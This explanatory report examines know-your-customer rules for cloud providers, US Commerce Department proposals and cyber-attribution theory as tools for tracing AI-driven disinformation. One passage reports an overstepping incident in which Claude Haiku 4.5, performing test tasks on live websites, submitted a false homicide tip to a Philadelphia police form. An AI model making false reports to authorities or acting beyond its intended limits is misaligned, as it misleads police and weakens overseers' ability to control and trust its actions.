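# Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing and the tracing of AI-enabled harms

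## How AI systems run on rented computers, and where know-your-customer rules come from

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish, verify and record who its customers are. Many countries impose one on banks to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Since 2021 the US government, some researchers and at least one large technology company have proposed similar rules for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, storage or servers on which customers run their own software. Many AI systems run on such rented machines. Supporters reason that if someone used one to flood a country with fake political posts, the provider would have a verified name on file, and investigators could trace the posts to the machine, then to the account, and then to a person. How far they could trace them depends a good deal on who rents what from whom.

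### From the chip to the user

A chatbot relies on a stack of businesses. The bottom layer is the data center, a building full of servers whose specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do many calculations at once. Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI* (2023) describes the rest of the stack using OpenAI's model GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed the model on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs, which Microsoft had built for them west of Des Moines, Iowa. The finished model ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in data centers in several countries. Other companies' software connected to it through an application programming interface (API), which carries prompts to the model and returns its output. The public mostly used it through applications such as ChatGPT.

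Each layer has a different customer. OpenAI, a model developer (a company that builds an AI model and may sell access to it), is a customer of Microsoft. A firm that builds a travel-planning app on the API is a customer of OpenAI, or of Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. The traveller who uses the app is the firm's customer. Companies and users in this chain do not necessarily know who is two steps away from them.

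US rules call what cloud providers sell "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). Executive Order 13984 (2021) defined it as processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". The definition covers part of a shared machine, a whole machine and free trials. The customer chooses the operating system and programs, while the provider manages the hardware. Selling a ready-made model's answers is a different business, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes it from the definition of a compute provider.

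Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, put the combined share of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud at about two-thirds of a market worth roughly $180 billion. A rule that bound these three companies could therefore reach most rented servers, but resellers would make it somewhat less effective. A reseller rents computing from a cloud provider and rents it out to others, so the provider's records may show only the reseller's name. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, complained in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are. If a reseller doesn't, a court order to the American provider yields very little.

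### Training, inference and downloadable models

Training builds a model by adjusting a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. The two place very different demands on a cloud.

Training a leading model is a single, very large computing job. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites growth in training compute by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such training required clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips in one location. Few customers rent on that scale, and a provider would find it hard to overlook one that does. Inference varies widely in scale. A popular chatbot needs data centers full of machines, while one person running a small model for personal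 use may need only one computer.

This difference shaped the proposals. Egan and Heim wanted their scheme to cover the developers of the most advanced models, so they set a threshold of computing power and left inference to be addressed later. But a propagandist can write fake posts by running inference on a model that somebody else has already paid to build, and a rule that applies only above a training threshold would not cover this.

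A developer's control over a model also depends on who holds its weights, or parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls and sells access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, run it. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer has no account to suspend and no log of prompts to check. Microsoft called it "currently trivial" to move weights across borders.

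### Three ways to run a propaganda campaign

Suppose an operator wants several hundred fake accounts to argue about an election, each in its own voice. This is an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The operator needs a language model to write the posts and can get one in at least three ways.

The easiest way for an operator to run an AI system is to pay a model developer for access. The developer then has a customer to identify, with an account, a stream of prompts, and usually a payment method. Some developers already go further. Anthropic began asking certain users of its Claude models for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026). If the operator goes through somebody else's application, the application's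 owner has the direct relationship and the developer sees only that owner. The cloud provider's customer is the developer, whose identity is already known, so a KYC rule that bound only cloud providers would add nothing in this case.

An operator who does not want a model's developer to read the prompts can rent a server with a GPU, download an open-weight model and run it there. The operator is then a customer of the cloud provider, or of a reseller that rents from the provider, but not of the developer. Cloud KYC makes the most sense in this case. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued that when a model is already openly available, compute providers may be uniquely placed to identify who deployed it and to stop an incident by switching it off. They compared this with authorities shutting down the servers of websites that sell illegal drugs. The comparison supports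 their point about stopping an incident but not their point about identification, since they note that the people behind such sites often remain anonymous. They also acknowledged that someone would first have to trace an incident to the right compute provider, and that the ability to do this needed more work.

Finally, the operator can buy a computer and run the open-weight model at home or in an office. Neither a cloud provider nor a model developer then has a customer to identify, though a shop may have a receipt for the graphics card. Egan and Heim were open to extending the term "compute provider" to hardware sellers and companies with large machines of their own, but only where the computing power could exceed their threshold, and a desktop computer falls far below it.

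In all three cases, the campaign still needs social media accounts, and probably email addresses, phone numbers and perhaps a few web domains. These come from other companies, which may or may not know who they are dealing with. An operator can also combine the methods, or switch from rented servers to their own computer if renting becomes inconvenient.

### What banks do

The model for all this is banking, where "know your customer" stands for several different jobs.

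When someone opens an account, the bank collects identifying details, such as a name, address and identification number, and checks them against documents or other records. Its written procedures for this are called its customer identification program. If the customer is a company, its registered name is of limited use, because anyone can set up a company. So the bank also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own a large share of it, with the threshold commonly set at 25 percent. If three shareholders held 60, 30 and 10 percent of a firm, the bank would have to identify the first two, and the third only if that person controlled the firm in some other way. If the 60 percent belonged to a second company, the bank would have to find out who owned or controlled that company.

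The bank then assesses how risky the customer is and what normal business would look like. It checks a cash-heavy trading company with owners in a country under sanctions more closely than a salaried employee, both at the start and later on. The bank compares payments with what it expected and sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report when something looks wrong. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* recounts that the US Bank Secrecy Act also requires banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. Banks keep the records so that investigators can use them long after the event.

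It is unclear how much of this carries over to servers. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host the most advanced AI than can hold a bank deposit, which ought to make supervision easier. This is a good argument about training large models, but a weaker one about a propagandist with a small model, who can rent from any company with a suitable machine. Also, a launderer's money passes through the bank, which sees the amount and usually the other party, whereas a propagandist's posts do their damage on a social network, and the cloud provider's ordinary business records show that a machine was rented for some number of hours.

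### How the idea reached the cloud

The first push for know-your-customer rules in cloud computing was a response to hacking and had little to do with AI. In 2020 investigators discovered the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia had entered the networks of the US and allied governments, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, as his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules making US cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September and received 21, but the effort then stalled as the industry pushed back, Allison and Triolo write. In May 2023 Microsoft applied the idea to AI, proposing that developers of powerful models "know the cloud" their models run on and that cloud operators know who is using a model for sensitive purposes. *Deployment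 Corrections* followed that autumn, and then Egan and Heim set out the full scheme, noting that US cloud providers still had no duty to verify anyone before renting out advanced AI computing. On 30 October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the planned requirements to foreign resellers and to foreign customers who train large models, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department combined both orders' requirements in one proposed rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposed rule had still not become law that March, when a copy was collected for *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. An export-control rule in force since 19 November 2026 does require overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries to identify their end users, as the Associated Press'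 *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. This was a marked change for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Refusing a customer and finding one

Allison and Triolo say the 2024 proposal was supposed to solve three problems at once: foreign hackers using American servers, Chinese companies getting around chip controls, and the dangers of advanced AI in general. For all three, supporters of KYC want it for two purposes, which they often treat as one.

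One purpose of know-your-customer rules is prevention, which means refusing service to dangerous customers before they do anything. To recognize them in advance, the provider needs something to check customers against, such as a sanctions list or a country of origin. The export rule of November 2026, for example, depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, a fact that exists before anyone rents a chip. The provider has no such fact to identify a propagandist with a genuine passport and a clean record.

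The other is attribution, establishing who is responsible for a harmful act after it happens. This requires less of the provider at sign-up, who doesn't have to guess what the customer intends. But it only works if the customer's identity is true, the records survive, and someone can connect the harm to the machine.

Executive Order 13984 served both purposes, tracing harms and preventing them. The White House complained that foreign hackers moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence before officials could obtain information through a subpoena, court order or warrant. The records it wanted providers to keep included the internet address, date and time of each access to an account. These records can't help a provider decide whether to accept a new customer, who has not logged in yet, but they are very useful to an investigator later. For prevention, the order let the Commerce Department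 bar accounts for particular people or for whole countries. Heim and colleagues separate the two purposes more clearly, putting record keeping for "post-incident attribution" under one heading and cutting off access under another.

Attribution and prevention overlap. Good attribution prevents some harm by deterring people who expect to be found, though presumably less when the operator works for a foreign state that will never hand anyone over. The main concern here is attribution, because the operator of a disinformation campaign will often look like any other customer when they open an account, and the need to identify them arises only after the posts are out.

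## What it means to attribute a harm to someone

In one hypothetical scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, journalists discover that opposition forces have used AI agents to destabilize a small country's government. The model's developer limits how many prompts customers can send, warns them about the change and informs the authorities. Over the following months "threat actors are identified", but the paper does not specify who identifies them or how.

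Supporters of know-your-customer rules want to make that part easier. But "identified" could mean that investigators found the computer that ran the agents, the people who operated it, or whoever paid those people. Researchers who study cyberattacks have argued about these differences for years, and their vocabulary mostly applies to disinformation too.

### The machine, the operator and the party behind them

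Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay, distinguishes three possible answers to who is responsible for an attack: a machine, the person who launched the attack, and the party ultimately responsible for it. A hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco shows how these can differ. The attack comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, an 84-year-old who has nothing to do with it. George, who is in Greece, has taken over her computer. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer mentioned having problems with some activity at the San Francisco facility, but the two men did not discuss hacking.

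To find Karen's computer, investigators look up which internet provider an internet address belongs to and subpoena the subscriber's name. This can fail if the provider keeps its logs only briefly or has many customers sharing one address. Finding George is harder, since traces on a computer can't prove who was using it. Lin compares this to a car that has killed a pedestrian, whose owner may not have been driving. One could plausibly hold the crime group, Russia, China or even Greece ultimately responsible. More evidence would help, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as responsibility. A state can ban hacking and fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it or do it itself, and governments have not agreed at which point a state becomes responsible.

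Lin's essay has little to do with cloud customers, but one passage comes close to the argument for registering them. A fingerprint, a photograph or a typing rhythm can single out one individual, but investigators can't name that person without a database to compare it with. Without one, they can establish at most that the same unknown person carried out two attacks. A cloud provider's customer register is such a database, connecting a rented server to a name. It helps investigators trace a machine to a person, but is much less useful for tracing that person to a sponsor.

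What needs to be identified depends on the purpose of the attribution. Defenders can stop an attack in progress by finding the machine and blocking it. A prosecutor needs to identify a person to charge. A government that wants to deter future attacks needs to identify the sponsor, who can always hire someone else to carry them out.

### A matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a matter of degree, and that investigators work on three levels with different degrees of certainty. The tactical level concerns how the attack worked, the operational level its overall design and what sort of attacker was capable of it, and the strategic level who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic, because technical traces can establish how someone broke in but rarely why. In a disinformation campaign,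 investigators might be nearly certain that 300 accounts posted from one server and fairly confident that a single team ran them, but able to do little more than guess who paid for it.

Rid and Buchanan mention that when an attacker rents servers, investigators may be able to get registration details and logs from the provider. Better identity checks would make the registration details more reliable. Yet in the cases they examined, the most convincing published evidence generally came from operators who made mistakes or didn't think about the traces they left. In one case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, then used photographs from Chen's online album to connect him to a Chinese military building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan treat a name like Chen's mainly as a step toward the ultimate goal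 of identifying an organization or government.

Other writers have questioned how often anyone needs the name. Lee, in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, points out that analysts often use "attribution" to mean grouping similar activity under an invented label such as "Sandworm". He reserves "true attribution" for determining the person, organization or state behind an attack, and thinks good analysts know when to avoid it. AI companies also group activity under labels, which can be enough to recognize an abuser who comes back. For example, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) refers to the people the company catches abusing its models as numbered or labelled "Generative Threat Groups".

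Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, disputes the common belief that attackers usually stay anonymous. He writes that attribution remains tedious, but investigators have attributed much of the significant activity, and states now have to think harder about when to accuse someone publicly. This weakens the claim that investigators can't manage without new identity rules. The claim may still hold for smaller attacks, because significant ones attract intelligence agencies and large budgets. Rid and Buchanan note that the damage often determines how much anyone spends on an investigation. For a mid-sized campaign of fake accounts, requesting a customer record might be justified even if involving an intelligence agency is not.

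Disinformation may also be harder to attribute than ordinary hacking. The CyberWire reports that Rid has pointed out that information operations aim to affect how an adversary thinks, and that their planners design them to make attribution difficult. A propagandist who poses as a worried local voter cares a great deal about what the target believes, while a hacker who steals blueprints may not care what the victim believes about the theft.

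### Detection, marking and liability

Attribution is different from detecting AI-made text, though the two are easily confused. A detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage, but even a perfect detector would not reveal who requested or posted it. A campaign that people wrote by hand would need attribution just as much.

Marking content with its origin gets a little closer to attribution. A developer can put a statistical pattern, or watermark, into a model's output, or attach a signed label that records which tool made a file. An investigator who finds such a mark may know which company to ask for account records. But a newspaper and a propagandist who use the same tool may produce the same mark, and someone running an open-weight model can often omit it.

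Legal liability depends on what the law forbids and whom it holds responsible. Investigators may identify the person who ran a campaign of political falsehoods but find that the campaign was legal where it was run, or that the person lives in a country that won't extradite them. Conversely, a company may have to pay for harm that nobody can trace to a particular employee.

### How much proof is enough

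Lin argues that the more serious the response, the more confident a decision-maker should be about who was responsible. A social network, for example, can ban an account without a court's permission and often without knowing the user's name, since it can act on its own rules and restore the account if it made a mistake. It might not explain the ban either. Lin notes that when Google and Facebook warned users about hacking by states, both companies withheld their evidence to avoid helping the hackers.

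A government that publicly accuses someone usually relies on intelligence agencies, which grade their confidence in their judgments. High confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid answer, though the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or doubtful. No law sets the grade a government must reach before it accuses someone, so Lin describes the test as whether the decision is reasonable given everything known. The public may expect a higher standard. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, critics argued that the published evidence was weak and suggested that a disgruntled insider was responsible instead. One security expert wanted evidence that would stand up in court.

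Sanctions must name their target, because banks have to know whose money to freeze. In the United States, courts that review a sanctions listing generally ask whether substantial evidence supports it. In Lin's list of American legal standards, this ranks below the "preponderance of the evidence" needed to win an ordinary civil case. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed the crime. The defendant can challenge the evidence, and a judge may exclude whatever the police gathered improperly, whereas intelligence analysts have no such rule for the evidence they use.

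How useful a verified customer record is therefore depends on why someone is attributing the harm. A platform can ban an account without one. A government that wants to impose sanctions could use the record to get a name it lacks. In a criminal case, the record might help the police get a search warrant, but it would hardly be enough on its own to convict anyone, because it shows who opened the account but not who was using it.

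The speed of attribution also matters. Prosecutors can work on a case for years, but Lin observes that it is hard to attribute an act both quickly and with high confidence, and that political leaders sometimes accept more uncertainty in order to respond quickly. If fake posts appear a week before an election, identifying who made them months later may still be useful for a trial, but it will be too late to help voters.

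### From a post to a paymaster

Suppose a post falsely claims that polling stations have closed early. To trace it to a sponsor, investigators have to make five connections. The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate how these steps combine.

| Connection | What might go wrong | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Post to the account or website that first published it | People shared it as a screenshot | 0.8 |
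| Account or website to a server | The operator used a service that hides internet addresses | 0.7 |
| Server to a named cloud customer | The customer gave a false name or rented through a reseller | 0.5 |
| Named customer to the real person who ran the campaign | The customer is a front, or someone stole the account | 0.6 |
| Real person to the paymaster | The money came in cash or through intermediaries | 0.4 |

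All five connections have to hold, so the chance of reaching the paymaster is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 7 percent. If a KYC rule raised the chance of getting from the server to a named customer from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the chance of reaching the paymaster would rise to about 11 percent. That is a large relative improvement, but tracing would still fail nearly nine times in ten. Even if the provider could name the customer every time, the chance would reach only 13 percent.

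If investigators need only identify the person who ran the campaign, they can skip the last connection, and the same rule raises the chance of attribution from about 17 to 27 percent. KYC is therefore easier to justify as a way to prosecute operators than as a way to expose foreign governments.

Multiplying the numbers like this assumes that the steps are independent. In real campaigns they probably aren't, because an operator who is careful about one thing tends to be careful about others. Suppose half of all operators are careless and investigators have a 0.9 chance of success at every step against them, but only a 0.3 chance against the careful half. The average at each step is 0.6, and multiplying five of these averages gives about 8 percent. But investigators would trace 59 percent of the careless operators and 0.2 percent of the careful ones, or about 30 percent overall. Multiplying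 the averages can therefore greatly understate the share of operators traced, and it hides the fact that almost all the operators traced are careless. Even if the identity check never failed, investigators would trace only 0.8 percent of the careful operators, assuming the other steps stayed the same.

The steps can also affect one another. A real name may lead to a bank account and then to the paymaster, so better identification can also improve the odds of success at later steps. But an operator who expects an identity check may avoid it by stealing an account or buying a computer.

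Investigators can also take other routes. For example, an informer might name the paymaster before anyone finds the server. Lin compares clues to several radars that each faintly detect a target in the same place. No single detection is convincing, but if the radars are independent, they are unlikely to all be wrong. Similarly, a customer's name that means little alone could be valuable alongside a payment and a leaked message.

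The calculation also assumes that every failed investigation identifies nobody, when it can instead identify an innocent person. Rid and Buchanan are wary of formal models of cyberattacks partly because abstraction can conceal a lack of insight. That warning applies here, since nobody has measured these five chances.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone steals the password to a small design firm's cloud account and runs fake accounts from its server. The provider checked the firm's identity properly, so its records lead investigators to the right machine and the right customer, but not to the thief. A second login factor, such as a code on a phone, makes this kind of theft harder, though Lin notes that someone could still force the account owner to log in at gunpoint. Strict identity checks could make the mistake worse, since a verified name looks more convincing. The firm is probably willing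 to share its logs, however, and these may show where the thief connected from. Investigators should treat the named customer as a witness until they have evidence that the customer is the culprit.

A public relations agency with an undisclosed client poses the opposite problem. The agency rents servers in its own name and truthfully identifies its beneficial owners. The client owns no part of the agency and is not in the provider's records, so investigators can find the people who ran the campaign and still not know who wanted it. *Honing Cyber Attribution* deals with states that hide their involvement in cyberattacks by delegating the work, and proposes assessing how likely a state is to delegate as a way to correct false positives from more technical methods. This might strengthen an intelligence assessment, but a court would want a contract, a payment or a witness. Knowing the agency's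 name helps here, because a court can order an agency with an office and a bank account to produce documents. Even those documents may not show that the client wanted 300 invented voters, since it may have asked only for "online promotion". Lin points out that subordinates sometimes go further than their leader intended.

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, so there may be no human intention behind a harm they cause. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an AI agent submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank.

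The sender was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the company's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. On 28 September, Anthropic discovered what had happened. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and they had not known about it until then.

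Lin's distinction between machine, human being and responsible party fits this case awkwardly. The machine was whatever server ran the test, but no human being wrote the tip or asked for it. In a journal version of the essay, Lin speaks more loosely of a perpetrator who is "often a human being", which leaves room for a model. Anthropic seems clearly to be the responsible party, because it designed the test, wrote the instructions and gave the model access to live websites. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines agent attribution as finding the operator responsible for deploying the agent, whether or not that operator intended harm.

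If Anthropic ran the test on rented servers, a customer record would have identified the right company, since it had no reason to hide its name. But the police had not noticed a harm, so they had no reason to trace one. They learned the source because the developer found it and told them.

Tracing the false homicide tip to Claude did not settle who, if anyone, had broken the law. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly give the police a false report, but *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police*, in The Times of Israel, points out that the law specifies "a person". Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude seemed to be creating example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The company discovered the tip ten weeks after Claude sent it, so it is hard to see which person could have known at the time that the report was false.

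## How a cloud provider would establish who its customer is

A customer register helps investigators only if the provider asked the right questions and checked the answers. The most detailed plan for this is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024. Each provider would write its own customer identification program and certify it to the department every year. The provider could fit the program to its size and risks as long as it met minimum duties.

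### Sorting foreign customers from American ones

The department drew its authority partly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on foreign threats. Providers would have to determine which customers were foreign and verify only those. The text that AGORA reproduces defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone located in the United States. If a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the provider would have no further identification duties for that account.

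This leaves some gaps. A foreign agent who rents an apartment in Ohio counts as a US person because they are located in the United States. A provider would have to check a Delaware company whose only owner is a Belgian living abroad. But if five Belgians each held 20 percent of the company and an American ran it, none of the Belgians would reach the 25 percent that makes someone a beneficial owner. The company could be treated as American unless one of them exercised "substantial control" over it, a phrase the department asked the public to help define.

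Providers would have to use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and cloud providers, objected that anyone on the internet might be foreign, so a careful provider would end up verifying everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the rule, expected providers to collect basic details from all prospective customers, though it expected them to verify only the foreign ones. It asked whether those details would be enough to tell the two groups apart. The coalition seems right that limiting the rule to foreigners would save providers less work than it appears to.

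### Collecting the details and checking them

Before opening an account for a foreign individual, the provider would have to obtain:

- a full legal name
- a home or business address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with dates and times

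A company would also give every name it trades under, the country under whose law it is organized, and the names of its beneficial owners. The owners would go through the same checks as a person opening an account. The provider can't collect all the internet addresses a customer will use before the account exists, so in practice it would record them as the customer logged in.

The bureau left out national identification numbers because it had concluded from public comments that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and wasn't necessary to establish identity. A provider who can see the customer's passport may not need the number, but an investigator is more likely to need it two years later if they have a common name and an address the customer has since left.

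The provider would then verify these details with documents, by other means, or both. It could ask for a passport or compare the name and address with a commercial database. The rule requires procedures that let the provider form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, but it does not list acceptable documents, and what counts as reasonable depends on the provider's own assessment of the risks. When a company opens an account, the provider would investigate its signatories and owners only if the ordinary checks failed or left doubts about the customer's identity, so a shell company with its paperwork in order might never face those further checks.

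If a check failed, the provider would follow its own written procedures on when to refuse an account, when to close one, and how to help a legitimate customer who had failed the check or had their identity stolen. The text is a little inconsistent about timing. Providers must have procedures for verifying customers before opening an account, but they must also set terms for using an account while verification continues, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The bureau asked whether to allow this early access. Early access could matter a great deal for attribution, because an influence operation before an election may need a server for only a week. Every year the provider would have to tell the department how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified, when it planned to cut each one off, and how it would stop the same people from signing up again.

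The provider would keep the identity records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The bureau chose this period so that law enforcement could still get the information if the account later came under suspicion. The file would contain the details collected, the methods and results of the checks, and an explanation of how the provider resolved any substantial discrepancy. The provider could keep either a copy or a description of each document. A note that an employee saw a valid passport would give an investigator almost no new information, because it would lack the photograph, date of birth and document number that a copy would show.

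Customers would also have to report new beneficial owners, and providers would periodically check that their customer information was still accurate. A provider that broke the rules would risk a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could be crimes.

### Resellers, exemptions and bans

A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have to run an identification program with the same checks and records. The American provider would have to make sure that it did, certify the reseller's program every year, and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller was neglecting its program, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account, and end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed the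 problem. Resellers in the United States would count as providers, though they could adopt the program of the company they rent from.

The American provider would usually receive a description of the reseller's program and some statistics, but the customers' names would stay with the reseller. An investigator who served a court order on the American provider would learn which reseller had rented the machine, but would have to get the customer's name from that reseller, a company abroad. The investigator would still be better off than if the reseller had never asked its customers who they were.

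A provider could avoid the identification duties altogether by persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it had a good program for preventing abuse. Its staff would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims, watch for them, and respond, for instance by suspending the account or calling the police. Senior management would have to approve the program. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement voluntarily and shared data with other companies to detect abuse.

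This exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop hackers, since a provider that notices an attack early may do more good than one that keeps copies of its customers' passports. It makes much less sense for tracing who caused a harm. An exempt provider might catch a propagandist and close the account, but have only an email address and a card number to give the police. Some commenters on an earlier outline of the rule in 2021 opposed exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the executive order.

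The Secretary could also impose "special measures," which are bans or conditions on accounts. One kind would cover foreigners in a country where a significant number of people obtained or resold American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The other would cover particular foreign persons with a pattern of such conduct. The definition of malicious cyber activity fits hacking better than propaganda. Before targeting a country, the Secretary would have to consider, among other things, whether it had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and how successful American officials had been in getting information from it. A measure would lapse after a year unless the Secretary renewed it. The bureau's documents are inconsistent about how soon a measure could begin. Its explanation of the rule gives 30 days after publication, but under the rule text no provider would have to act within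 the first 180 days.

### What it would cost, and who objected

The bureau estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total, with one-time expenses spread over ten years. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it assumed 25 providers and no American resellers. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud computing. The average annual cost per company is roughly $11,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end, which would be a much heavier burden for a small reseller than for Amazon. The bureau said it lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars.

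The bureau also estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and recording them would take an employee 20 minutes on average. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put this at $39 per customer and contrasted it with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on a single review. The comparison is loose because a bank's review can also cover the customer's risks and expected business, and the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews. Still, 20 minutes looks optimistic for a foreign company with three owners in different countries, since the provider must verify each owner.

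By the bureau's account, commenters on the 2021 outline generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted the record-keeping duties to cover a broad range of services. Most worried about the cost. Some thought that capable hackers would get around the checks, and others warned that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

The coalition was much more hostile in its April 2024 comments and asked the department to withdraw the rule. It complained that, more than three years after the original executive order, there was still no reliable data on which cloud services criminals used or how much identity checks would help. Its best evidence was a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives. The committee had concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely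 to reduce abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. This is a serious objection to the rule as a way of preventing abuse. However, identity checks may still help investigators find attackers they don't deter, which the passage the coalition quotes does not address.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, submitted more sympathetic comments, which it summarizes in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. It supported the goal of tracing and prosecuting malicious users but wanted providers to collect less information and keep it for a shorter time. A separate part of the rule would require providers to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. The group argued that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers from giving the government much of that customer information without a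 subpoena or other legal process.

### What a longer list would add

A few months before the Commerce Department's rule, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme that would have applied only above a high threshold of computing power. Providers would have collected more information than under the rule, but from far fewer customers. Egan and Heim borrowed from banking to list the information required, and offered the list as a starting point for consultation with providers.

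A cloud provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, its tax number, its basic governing documents and the names of its directors and senior managers. Directors are useful to an investigator even when they are only fronts. Someone who lends a name to one company for a fee often does it for others, so the same director might connect a server to a dozen companies that otherwise seem unrelated. The investigator can also ask the director who pays the fee.

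For each owner and key employee, the provider would record any aliases, the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. These details distinguish people who share a name. They also let investigators match a person to border, tax and company records, which often can't be done reliably with only a name and a business address.

The customer would also state what the computing was for. The provider usually couldn't verify this, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, because providers take pride in not looking at customers' data, and some sell services that make it technically impossible. But if a customer claimed to be modelling crop yields and was actually running 300 invented voters, the lie would later be evidence of intent to deceive, which is often hard to prove.

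If a cloud provider asked its customers about subleasing, investigators would know whether the named customer was the end user. If it was not, they could go straight to the next company instead of spending weeks on a reseller that had no part in the campaign.

Under the continued monitoring that Egan and Heim propose, the provider would watch how much computing a customer used, how its chips were connected and whether the pattern matched the stated purpose. This is less intrusive than it sounds, and probably less useful for tracing propaganda. It could reveal that a customer that had claimed to be running a finished model was training a new one, but it would not distinguish a furniture shop's chatbot from one that writes political posts, since both involve running a finished model.

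They also wanted providers to share information so they could catch customers who split a large project among several companies, and to keep records of customers they turned away. From those records, an investigator might find that someone whom one provider refused in March got a server from another in April under a slightly different name. The Commerce proposal allows providers to share threat information but does not require it.

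### A three-week-old company

Suppose Pavel, who lives in Europe, wants to rent servers for a disinformation campaign without using his own name. He forms a company called Larch Digital and pays Marta, who knows nothing about the campaign, to be its nominee director, which means she holds the title but follows his instructions. Three weeks later, Larch rents several servers from a reseller in another European country, which rents them from an American provider. The table shows what would be on file under each design, assuming for now that Larch uses enough computing for Egan and Heim's scheme to apply.

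| Information | Commerce proposal | Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's name, address and country | Yes | Yes |
| Date the company was formed | Only if the reseller checked incorporation papers | Yes, from proof of incorporation |
| Marta's name as director | Not required | Yes |
| Pavel's name as owner | Yes, if Larch discloses it | Yes, if Larch discloses it |
| Pavel's date of birth and ID number | Not required, though a passport copy would show them | Yes, if Larch names him |
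| Card or wallet that paid | Yes | Not on the list |
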